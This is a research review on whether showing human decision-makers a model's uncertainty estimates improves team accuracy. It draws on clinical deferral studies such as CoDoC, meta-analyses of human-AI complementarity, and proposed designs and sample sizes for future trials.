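In a second part, participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a roster, with or without a short reason for each. They accepted about the same number either way (4.5 and 4.4). Eye tracking showed that they spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the roster when they saw reasons, so some may have read the reason instead of checking the suggestion.

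### What doctors do with a model's output

Most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that language models made them feel less uncertain, mainly by confirming what they already thought. One described "a false sense of security" when the model agreed. The interviews show that some doctors know this reassurance can be misplaced, but they can't show how often it was.

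*Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* (2023) compared doctors' judgements before and after they used a model that predicts bacteria in the blood. Their sensitivity (the share of infected patients they identified) rose, but their specificity (the share of uninfected patients they correctly ruled out) did not change. The paper suggests that doctors put safety first because missing an infection can be fatal. The model was about equally accurate whether or not the doctors were unsure. This is promising for complementarity, because the model's errors were not concentrated among the patients doctors were unsure about.

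Showing professionals a model's uncertainty can also affect their work in unexpected ways. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025) describes a test in which an oncologist outlined the area to treat with radiation for 35 prostate cancer patients, then did so again four weeks later with a map of the model's uncertainty. The researchers expected the oncologist to focus on areas of high uncertainty, but for the prostate, areas of low uncertainty had the most influence, perhaps because the oncologist trusted the model there. However, the oncologist always had the map in the second round, so some of the changes could have come from repeating the task.

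*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) uses a stronger design, a randomised crossover study in which eight pathologists read slides with and without a model's help. But the model's predicted diagnosis, its probabilities and a heatmap were shown together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

Studies like these are a small part of the medical literature on uncertainty. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, surveyed methods for preparing data, training models and evaluating them. They conclude that clinical deployment "remains limited", that many methods lack input from clinicians, and that researchers focus much more on training than on the stage where someone makes a clinical decision. They don't count how many methods have reached clinicians, so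 their survey is evidence that few have, but it doesn't give a percentage.

### Deferral tested on recorded decisions

The best-known clinical work on deferral is CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC adds learning to defer on top of an existing diagnostic model, without changing that model, and uses only the model's confidence score to determine when to defer.

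Its largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two centres in England between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the British system, two radiologists read each mammogram, and sometimes a third opinion settles the result.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
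| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Both CoDoC rows use settings chosen to reduce false positives. With deferral to double reading, the system would have called back 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, while using a third as many human readings and finding about the same number of cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

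In the last row, CoDoC with one radiologist had slightly fewer false alarms than double reading, but it would have caught about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues also say that this version was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of a single reader's workload, which is a generous description of that result. They counted a result as "non-inferior" if it fell short by less than five percentage points, a wide margin for missed cancers.

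The other tests used different models and countries. In one US dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many human readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial models on chest X-rays from people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the models. The other two were already much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC didn't significantly improve them. Even when the researchers let the deferral rule learn from the test cases, which gives it an unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. Hospitals could usefully run this check before buying a deferral system, because the check can show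 that no rule based on the model's confidence would help.

All of these results come from retrospective data. Dvijotham and colleagues say they simulated deployment, and Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described the medical settings as "hypothetical". The radiologists made their decisions while reading ordinary screening mammograms, of which about 1.6% were from women with cancer. They might decide differently if they received only the third or so that were difficult for a model.

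Several other claims about saving doctors' time also rest on recorded cases:

- *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022) reports that using uncertainty reduced the share of patients deferred to human experts from 54% to 49% at the same level of performance.
- *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) reports that a system for grading liver scarring reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.
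- *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used records from a chest X-ray tool that was already in use, and estimated that predicting when radiologists would disagree with it could reduce their workload by 4.8%.

The figures range from about 5% to 92% because the studies examined different tasks and defined the work saved differently, so the range is of little use for predicting the savings at a particular hospital.

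Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, used an AI agent in place of a doctor. A model checked chest X-rays for eight findings, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by running it 30 times with random parts switched off. The agent received the results for 500 cases and decided for each finding whether to accept the model's answer or request a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist.

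The agent caught 63% of the model's errors when it saw the raw predictions and uncertainty scores, and 79% when it saw the same information as a simple warning flag. On findings where the model was relatively uncertain, the share that the agent confidently got wrong fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Most of this fall came from the agent asking for more checks. It settled 16% of these findings itself instead of 34%, which would have reduced confident mistakes to 4.0% even if its error rate on the findings it settled had stayed the same. Each extra check takes someone's time. Hauke and colleagues say that the clinical value still needs validation with human clinicians. This experiment is not evidence that a flag would suit a busy radiologist better than a score, though it might.

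### Prospective use

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues compared double reading with and without AI support at several screening sites in Germany. The study is observational, so differences between the women or the radiologists in the two groups could have affected the results. Because it compares AI support as a whole with ordinary practice, it can't show how much an uncertainty estimate contributed.

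The breast pathology study also collected new cases after its researchers had fixed the model's thresholds, so they could not adjust the thresholds to fit the results. This is a better test of the model than using old slides. To find out whether uncertainty estimates improve care, researchers would still need a human uplift study with clinicians and new patients.

A limited search found no prospective trial of this kind since 2025 in radiology, pathology or triage, though it could easily have missed one. Recent papers also describe the question as open. Hauke and colleagues cite a systematic review that concluded that the benefits of uncertainty estimates for doctors working with AI were "largely uninvestigated". *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, reports that a model's uncertainty identified badly outlined images quite well when the scans were noisy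 (AUROC 0.843). It calls for prospective studies with neuroradiologists to test whether warnings change how they review scans and help them catch errors in the time they have.

### Obstacles in practice

Time pressure could cancel the benefit of an accurate estimate. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, a review, warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, fragment doctors' work and lead to errors, and that overloaded doctors may struggle to take in confidence estimates as well. Even in the nurse-scheduling study, conducted in a quiet room, one participant complained of "far too much information". Showing uncertainty only when it should change what someone does would reduce this burden, but designers would have to choose the threshold for showing it well.

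Professionals are also responsible for the result. A doctor may worry about having to defend overruling a model that is 95% confident, or about being blamed for following it without thinking for herself. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that doctors don't have a legal duty to follow a model just because it is more accurate on average. Such a duty would also depend on lawful approval, the hospital's endorsement, whether the model suits the case and whether the doctor can interpret it. Without these, a doctor who overrules the model reasonably and openly should not be liable. This is a legal argument, not evidence of how doctors behave. The bacteraemia results suggest that doctors may respond more to high-risk predictions than to low-risk ones. If so, low-risk predictions would save less work than their accuracy implies.

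It can take years to learn an outcome. Online participants often learned it within seconds, but in the English screening data, researchers needed 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer. At the rate in that dataset, a centre that screened 10,000 women a year could expect about 160 cancers in each year's group, but would wait more than three years for the complete results. A ward manager has a much better chance to learn from feedback, because she finds out within a month whether the staffing forecast was right.

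This delay makes it hard to notice when a model's calibration drifts. The CoDoC tests provide evidence of a related problem, although they measured accuracy, not calibration, and compared places, not years. The model trained mainly on British mammograms performed worse at a US screening centre. CoDoC still outperformed both the model and the radiologists there, after the researchers retrained its deferral rule on local cases with known outcomes. A hospital whose patients or scanners changed last year would not yet have those outcomes for its cases since the change.

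Deferral can make drift harder to detect in another way. Updating CoDoC's rule requires the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome for each case. Once a hospital uses CoDoC, clinicians no longer read the cases the model handles alone. If the model got worse on those cases, the hospital could eventually see that from the outcomes, but it would have no recent readings to show whether its radiologists would do better. It could keep sending a random sample of these cases to radiologists, though this would use some of the time the system was meant to save.

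## What the pooled experiments show

Most of the experiments described so far are too small to measure a modest benefit from an uncertainty estimate. A meta-analysis can help by averaging the results of many experiments. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published one covering 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people, the model and the team each performed. Many had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 results.

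Each result is expressed as Hedges' $g$, which is Cohen's $d$ with a correction for small samples. If participants' scores typically differ from the average by ten percentage points, a $g$ of 0.5 means that the average scores in the two conditions differ by about five points.

On average, teams did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a result called human augmentation. But they did not show complementarity, because on average they did worse than the better of the person or the model alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

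### Who was better to begin with

The shortfall comes entirely from experiments in which the model was better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the two situations separately:

| Better alone | Number of results | Team compared with the person | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The two figures in the bottom row are the same because the person was better than the model, so both columns compare the team with the person alone. When the model was better, people gained more from its help, but they would have gained even more by copying its answer every time.

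In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. Stubbornness could also explain much of the shortfall, because someone who keeps many of her first answers loses accuracy if the model's answers are usually better.

The overall average also depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. The model alone did better than the human alone in about two thirds of the results. If the split had been even, the figures in the table would average about −0.07 instead of −0.23.

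The statistical model that Vaccaro and colleagues fitted implies that true effects typically differ from the average by about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall. In 140 of the 315 results on decision accuracy, the team scored higher than both the person and the machine-learning model. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular bank should let its officers overrule its model.

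More recent experiments show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Teams did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

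### The finding on confidence

The 2024 meta-analysis also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. One was whether participants saw the model's confidence. It made no significant difference to either comparison:

| Did participants see the model's confidence? | Number of results | Team compared with the person | Team compared with the better of the two |
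|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 101 | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| No | 269 | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

Explanations made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry". They instead recommend studying the relative skill of people and models, the type of task and the division of labour.

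This advice conflicts with the complaint that researchers have neglected uncertainty estimates, since there is less reason to run more experiments on showing confidence if it makes no difference. But a non-significant moderator doesn't show that a display has no effect. To show that an effect is absent or negligible, an analysis has to rule out every effect large enough to matter.

Compared with the better of the person or the model working alone, teams did 0.17 better in the results with a confidence display than in those without one. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the interval for this difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.45. That range includes both zero and a benefit of 0.29, which would be enough to eliminate the average shortfall in the "No" row.

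The analysis could easily miss a smaller benefit. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, adding a probability helped about a quarter as much as the prediction itself. A quarter of the typical gain from a model's help is roughly 0.15, and by the same rough calculation, the pooled comparison had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Nor does the analysis show that confidence displays remove the shortfall, because the two rows don't differ significantly from each other.

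The comparison with people alone is less favourable to confidence displays. On this measure, teams that saw the model's confidence did 0.07 worse than teams that didn't, with an interval for the difference from about −0.26 to 0.12. If the two groups of experiments were otherwise alike, that would be fairly good evidence against a large average gain from showing confidence.

### Comparing different experiments

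Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across experiments that differed in their tasks, models and participants as well as in whether people saw the model's confidence, so the two groups of experiments may not be alike. They did not compare people in the same experiment who did and didn't see the model's confidence. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for instance, could not provide that comparison, because everyone who got help saw the model's confidence.

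A difference in relative skill could produce both gaps between the rows even if displaying confidence had no effect. Suppose the share of results in which people were better than the model was 18 percentage points higher with a confidence display than without one. Based on the earlier table, this would raise the comparison with the better of the two by 0.18 × 0.92 = 0.17 and lower the comparison with the person by 0.18 × 0.34 = 0.06, which almost exactly matches the observed differences. An imbalance in the other direction could hide a real benefit of displaying confidence. The data are public, so somebody could check whether relative skill differed between the two groups of results.

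The "Yes" row also combines very different displays. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether participants saw the model's confidence, but not whether it was calibrated. A score can be well calibrated, badly calibrated or invented by the experimenter and still count as a "Yes". The average effect is therefore weak evidence of what a good estimate can do.

The coding also doesn't record how much a perfect user could have gained. An experiment with participants like Omar, the loan officer who is worse than the model even on its unsure cases, would show no complementarity however good the estimates were. The same estimates could produce a gain if the participants were like Dana, who is better than the model on those cases. A meta-analysis of both experiments would show a small average benefit, which would be misleading about each of them.

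### Whether to follow the advice

Vaccaro and colleagues apply a different standard to the division of labour than to confidence displays. Only four results, from three experiments, came from systems that assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the model in advance. They averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so this moderator wasn't significant either. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues list it among the "significant" moderators that deserve more attention. Studying something promising is reasonable when data are scarce, but the same argument applies to confidence displays.

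One of those three experiments also depended on uncertainty estimates. Hemmer and colleagues built a system that classified an image itself if it was more confident than it predicted a person would be, and otherwise passed the image to a person. The team was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. Deferral of this kind relies on confidence estimates, so a researcher who switched from studying confidence displays to studying the division of labour could still need good uncertainty estimates.

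A later result is another reason for caution about moderators that showed no significant effect. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002), although explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. The change could be due to the different AI systems in the newer experiments, or to the researchers testing many moderators without correcting for the number of tests. They call these analyses exploratory and don't discuss a corresponding result for confidence displays.

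Average performance can also obscure rare, serious errors. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee who read an early version of the 2024 paper argued that these errors are why people supervise models in high-stakes settings. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by adding a discussion of measures that weight errors by their severity. An uncertainty estimate that helped a doctor catch one more cancer in a thousand cases would barely change her accuracy, but it could still be worth showing.

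The advice is partly right, since the two rows on relative skill differ by 0.92, over five times the difference between the two rows on confidence. A researcher who adds a confidence display to a task where people are worse than the model on every kind of case will probably be disappointed. That is a good reason to choose tasks more carefully, but the pooled results are too imprecise, and the displays too varied, to justify giving up on confidence displays.

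### Feedback and learning

Another response to the meta-analysis is that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the model. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how the experiments in the same 74 papers were run. Participants typically made 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or outcome feedback. Participants saw the right answers during the main task in only ten of the 74 studies, and only three of those examined how people's use of the model changed over time.

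Berger and colleagues then compared teams with the better of the person and the model, both when participants received feedback and when they didn't. The intervals in this table are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. A Bayes factor of 2.4 means that the data were 2.4 times as likely if feedback had an effect as if it had none.

| Results included | Without feedback | With feedback | Bayes factor |
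|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 2.4 |
| Only those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 21 |
| Only those without AI explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.6 |

Across all results, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, with an estimated difference of 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69) between results with and without feedback. The evidence is much stronger among results with explanations, where the difference is 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Even there, the interval for the positive estimate with feedback includes zero, so the evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for complementarity in the group with feedback.

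The proposed mechanism is plausible. A participant who sees an explanation and then learns the right answer can gradually work out which explanations go with the model's mistakes. If she never learns the answer, a persuasive explanation may just make her agree with the model more often.

But these results are correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, because none of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the moderators from the original paper, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes a single confounding feature less likely to explain the result, but it can't rule out unrecorded features or several features acting together.

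The most striking estimate also rests on only 24 results. The supplement to the May 2026 preprint *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* lists five publications that gave participants both feedback and explanations, including the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Teams in that experiment did better than people alone and the model alone, which would count as a success for explanations with feedback, but they did just as well without the explanations.

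Berger and colleagues say they used the coding from Vaccaro and colleagues, but they report 172 results with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues report 142. The preprint concluded that explanations help "only" when people can check the model's reliability through feedback. The published version changed this to "mainly", which is still a strong claim to base on a correlation.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams fell short by almost the same amount with explanations (−0.25) and without them (−0.21). Splitting the results by feedback revealed a large difference that this comparison had hidden. An average could hide opposite patterns for confidence displays too. Berger and colleagues describe confidence as another cue that people could learn to use, but they report no test of whether confidence displays work better with feedback.

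Thirty decisions would be too few to learn how reliable a model's confidence is anyway. If the model's predictions are spread evenly over five confidence levels, a participant sees six at each level. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, about one participant in three would see four or fewer of the six predictions made with 80% confidence turn out correct, and could reasonably conclude that the model was overconfident.

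Berger and colleagues looked at learning within three studies that had data on individual decisions. Over time, participants followed a more accurate model more closely, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This is more direct evidence of learning than the comparison between studies, though following a better model more often can bring a team up to the model's performance without taking it further. All 370 results also come from artificial settings, where an experimenter can reveal the right answer at once, which a bank or hospital often can't do.

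## Studies that would close the gaps

Pooled results compare experiments that differ in many ways at once, so they can't isolate what an uncertainty estimate adds to a prediction. A randomised human uplift study could, especially if researchers added a fourth group that sees an uninformative estimate:

| Group | What participants see besides the case |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Prediction only | The model's prediction |
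| Real estimate | The prediction and its uncertainty estimate |
| Shuffled estimate | The prediction and an uncertainty estimate from some other case |

The difference between the alone group and the prediction-only group is the value of the prediction. The difference between the prediction-only group and the real-estimate group is what a bank would gain by also showing its officers the estimate. But that gain might have nothing to do with the quality of the estimate, because any percentage could remind officers that the model makes mistakes or make them read the application more slowly.

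A group shown shuffled estimates would control for the effect of seeing percentages at all. Researchers would randomly reassign the model's real estimates to different cases. Participants would see the same percentages equally often, but a prediction marked 90% would be right no more often than one marked 60%. If participants shown the real estimates did better than those shown the shuffled ones, the information in the estimates must have made the difference.

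Some evidence suggests that an uninformative display can change results. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the model's answer with a random heatmap scored higher than those who saw only the answer, according to Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They also accepted the answer more often, which helps when the model is much more accurate than its users. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a placebo test on written explanations of energy forecasts and found that adding text raised readers' stated confidence, whatever the text contained. However, their readers were language models standing in for people.

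The trial would still need the prediction-only group, because shuffled estimates can do harm. An officer who believes them will reject some good predictions that were randomly given an estimate of 55%. Real estimates could therefore work better than shuffled ones without working better than no estimates.

None of the experiments described so far has all four groups. Marusich and colleagues had three of them, with about 150 people in each, but none was shown an uninformative estimate. Villavicencio and colleagues had four groups, but all three of their displays showed real estimates.

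Accuracy should be the main measure. A useful second measure is Poelitz and colleagues' acceptance gap, which is how often people accept right answers minus how often they accept wrong ones. In their puzzle, the gap was one percentage point with the model's original messages and 38 points with well-targeted hedges. Ratings of the experience would be a poor substitute, because participants found the interaction smoothest with the original messages and least smooth in the two groups that made the best decisions.

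### Varying calibration and separation independently

An estimate can fail because its percentages are too high or too low, or because it doesn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. A trial that compares only a good estimate with a shuffled one can't separate the effects of these failures, since shuffling causes both. If the model is right 75% of the time, the predictions marked 90% after shuffling are also right about 75% of the time, so those estimates are overconfident as well as uninformative. An estimate that varies from case to case can't be both calibrated and uninformative, because calibration requires the 90% predictions to be right more often than the 60% ones.

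Researchers can vary the two properties independently with partly informative estimates. Suppose the model is right on 75 of 100 cases, and its estimate is 90% for half of them and 60% for the rest, with perfect calibration. Moving a random third of each half into the other gives groups in which 80% and 70% of the predictions are right. Raising the displayed percentages then makes the estimates overconfident without changing how well they separate right from wrong:

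| | Calibrated | Overconfident by 14 points on average |
|---|---|---|
| Better separation (AUC 0.70) | 60% or 90% | 80% or 98% |
| Worse separation (AUC 0.57) | 70% or 80% | 84% or 94% |

All four versions use the same predictions. If team accuracy varies only with separation, developers should work on separation. If it varies only with calibration, they can get most of the benefit by recalibrating the percentages afterwards, which is much easier.

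Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, have already varied separation. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. They did this 100 times and saw the right answer after each trial.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's first answers | People's final answers |
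|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The group in the top row had an AUC of 0.50, so it was effectively a shuffled-estimate group. Better separation of right from wrong answers clearly improved people's final answers, and an AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than each of three AIs that were right 66% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that the information in an estimate matters, not just its appearance.

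Li and Steyvers's study leaves two questions for the larger trial. It had no prediction-only group, so it can't show whether an estimate with an AUC of 0.76 is better than none, and it did not vary calibration separately. Most real systems fall far short of an AUC of 0.99. At a more realistic 0.76, final accuracy was only two points higher than with the uninformative estimate, in groups of just over 20 people.

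### What an ideal user could gain

Before recruiting participants for the main trial, researchers should check whether the estimate could improve decisions. Guo and colleagues provide a way to do this by imagining a rational user who knows how often the person and the model are each right, given everything on the screen, and chooses whose answer to follow in each case.

In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, the officer and the model were both right on 58. They disagreed on 30, of which the model was right on 18 and the officer on 12. Someone who had to follow one of them every time would pick the model and be right on 76. Guo and colleagues call this the rational baseline.

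Now suppose the model is confident in 20 of the disagreements and right in 16 of them, and unsure in the other ten and right in two. An ideal user would follow the model on the 20 and the officer on the ten, which gives 58 + 16 + 8 = 82 right decisions, the rational benchmark. The estimate can therefore add at most six right decisions in a hundred, however the display is designed.

Researchers can calculate these figures after a small pilot, because they need only the model's output and people's unaided answers. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, they should choose another task. Guo and colleagues found this problem in Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the model was so much better than people that even an ideal user would have gained little from human judgement. Hullman and colleagues suggest using the same approach to compare forms of uncertainty, such as a probability and a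 prediction set, before testing either on people.

After the trial, the benchmark helps explain what went wrong. Suppose the officer follows the model on 25 of the 30 disagreements and gets 19 of them right, for a total of 77. She has achieved complementarity, but she has gained only one of the six available decisions. An ideal user who also had to follow the model 25 times would do so on all 20 confident predictions and five unsure ones, and would expect to score 58 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 79. If $R$ is the rational benchmark, $R^m$ the best score at her level of reliance and $B$ her actual score, her shortfall splits into two parts:

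$$\underbrace{R - B}_{82-77} = \underbrace{(R - R^m)}_{82-79} + \underbrace{(R^m - B)}_{79-77}$$

She loses three decisions by following the model too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and two more by following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by the six available decisions so that experiments with different tasks can be compared. The bank could try to fix the reliance loss by telling her how accurate she and the model are overall. To fix the discrimination loss, she has to get better at recognizing which cases to follow the model on, which an uncertainty estimate is meant to help her do.

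Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting every wrong prediction that someone accepts, even if the prediction had a 90% chance of being right and accepting it was sensible. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* reports that showing uncertainty did not reduce over-reliance, but a count of accepted mistakes can't show whether people ignored the estimates or used them reasonably and were unlucky.

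Guo and colleagues applied their method to the law school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where every assisted group saw the model's confidence. The teams beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Participants followed the model somewhat too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. People therefore struggled to tell when to follow the model even with a calibrated probability, although the analysis can't show whether they misjudged the model or themselves.

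The benchmark can be too high when each case contains a long text. Almost every combination of case and prediction is then unique, so a calculation that treats the sample as the full population lets the ideal user choose as if they already knew the outcomes. Guo and colleagues used this calculation as an upper bound and grouped similar cases to get a lower bound. Their conclusions held with both. The method also applies only to choices between the person's answer and the model's, so it doesn't cover an officer who settles on a figure halfway between two estimates.

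Li and Steyvers derived a formula for a simpler ideal user, whose own accuracy $c$ is the same on every case. If $\theta$ is the model's accuracy and $d$ is the distance between its average confidence on right and wrong predictions (measured on the log-odds scale, in standard deviations), the best possible team accuracy is

$$c\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

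where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. The part multiplied by $c$ covers cases where she keeps her own answer, and the rest covers right predictions that she follows. For people who are right 55% of the time and an AI that is right 66% of the time, the formula gives 71%, 76% and 82% for AUCs of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. Participants reached 69%, 73% and 78%, so they captured a good part of the possible gain. They also had feedback after every trial and a task with no distracting text, which may be why they did better than the participants with law school questions.

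People can fall much further short of what they could achieve by copying the AI. In an experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the possible information value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. People who saw the predictions reached only 30%, less than half of the AI's share.

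### How many people the trial needs

A gain of three percentage points would matter to a bank that makes thousands of decisions, but it is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 73% at the 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.73\times0.27)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}550$$

independent decisions. Decisions by one person aren't independent, however, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes $m$ decisions and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 40 decisions per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95. Each group then needs about 10,470 decisions, or 262 people, and the whole trial needs 1,048.

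The assumed correlation is plausible. In the dot experiment, people's unaided accuracy over 100 trials had a standard deviation of 12 points. Chance alone would produce about 5, and the excess implies a correlation of about 0.05. If the true correlation were 0.10, each group would need 435 people, so the correlation is worth estimating in a pilot.

Having each person make more decisions does little to reduce the number of people needed. Doubling the decisions from 40 to 80 each lowers the number from 262 to 220 per group, and with this correlation no number of decisions lowers it below 178. Researchers also can't use the same 40 cases for everyone, because the result might depend on those cases. If they plan three comparisons and use the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, each group needs about 350 people instead of 262.

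By the same calculation, the groups of about 150 in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues were large enough to reliably detect a gain of about four points but not three. A trial with 1,048 people is large for this field but not especially expensive. Marusich and colleagues paid $5 per person for a session of about this length, so payments would total $5,240 before fees.

The sample size also matters if the trial finds no effect. With 262 people per group, an observed difference of zero would have an interval of about two points either side, which would rule out a three-point gain. If the rational benchmark had shown plenty of room for improvement, this result would be strong evidence against showing the estimate in that task. A small trial can't provide such evidence. In one test by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but only 35% of the estimated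 probability lay in the range they had defined as practically no effect.

### Whether better scores lead to better decisions

Developers could avoid most human trials if a score they can compute without participants predicted team performance. Devic and colleagues list whether a score can do this as one of the questions they want researchers to study. To answer it, researchers have to compare many estimation methods, because each method gives only one data point, however many people take part.

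Researchers could test how well ECE, the Brier score and AUROC predict the accuracy of human-model teams. They could take one model's predictions on a fixed pool of cases, estimate the uncertainty with 30 methods, and compute the three metrics for each method before assigning 50 people to it. All 1,500 participants would see predictions from the same model, so the model's accuracy couldn't explain differences in team accuracy between the methods.

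With 50 people per method, each team average would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the methods' true effects had a standard deviation of two points, that noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to an observed one of about 0.53. A study of 30 methods would probably detect a correlation of that size, but a study of ten probably wouldn't.

Researchers should choose methods that ECE and AUROC rank differently. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and the AUC of confidence across 102 versions of language models on one reading test. If ECE and AUROC were as strongly correlated across the chosen methods, researchers couldn't tell which one was responsible for better decisions. Recalibrating some methods and deliberately distorting others would break the correlation.

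If ECE did not predict team accuracy, or stopped predicting it after controlling for AUROC, developers would have little reason to keep optimising ECE for users. The card players who saw the estimates with the lowest calibration error corrected their mistakes least often, which is already some evidence against optimising ECE for this purpose.

There may also be no score based on the model alone that predicts team accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that ordinary benchmarks measure the value of a model's output by itself, while a team depends on its value when combined with what the person knows. Dana and Omar, for example, got different results from the same model. The study should therefore include a joint score, such as the rational benchmark computed from people's unaided answers. If the joint score predicted team accuracy well and the others didn't,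 developers would need a set of recorded human answers for each task, but not a new experiment for each method.

### Feedback over repeated sessions

None of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned outcome feedback at random. Berger and colleagues note that only six of the 124 studies in another review provided feedback. A later experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), included conditions with and without real-time feedback, but it focused on how the AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves.

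A direct test would cross the two factors: whether people see the estimate and whether they receive feedback. Each person would make 200 decisions over five sessions of 40, with 40 decisions at each of five confidence levels. Nobody would receive feedback in the last session, so that researchers could measure what people had learned rather than how they reacted to the previous answer.

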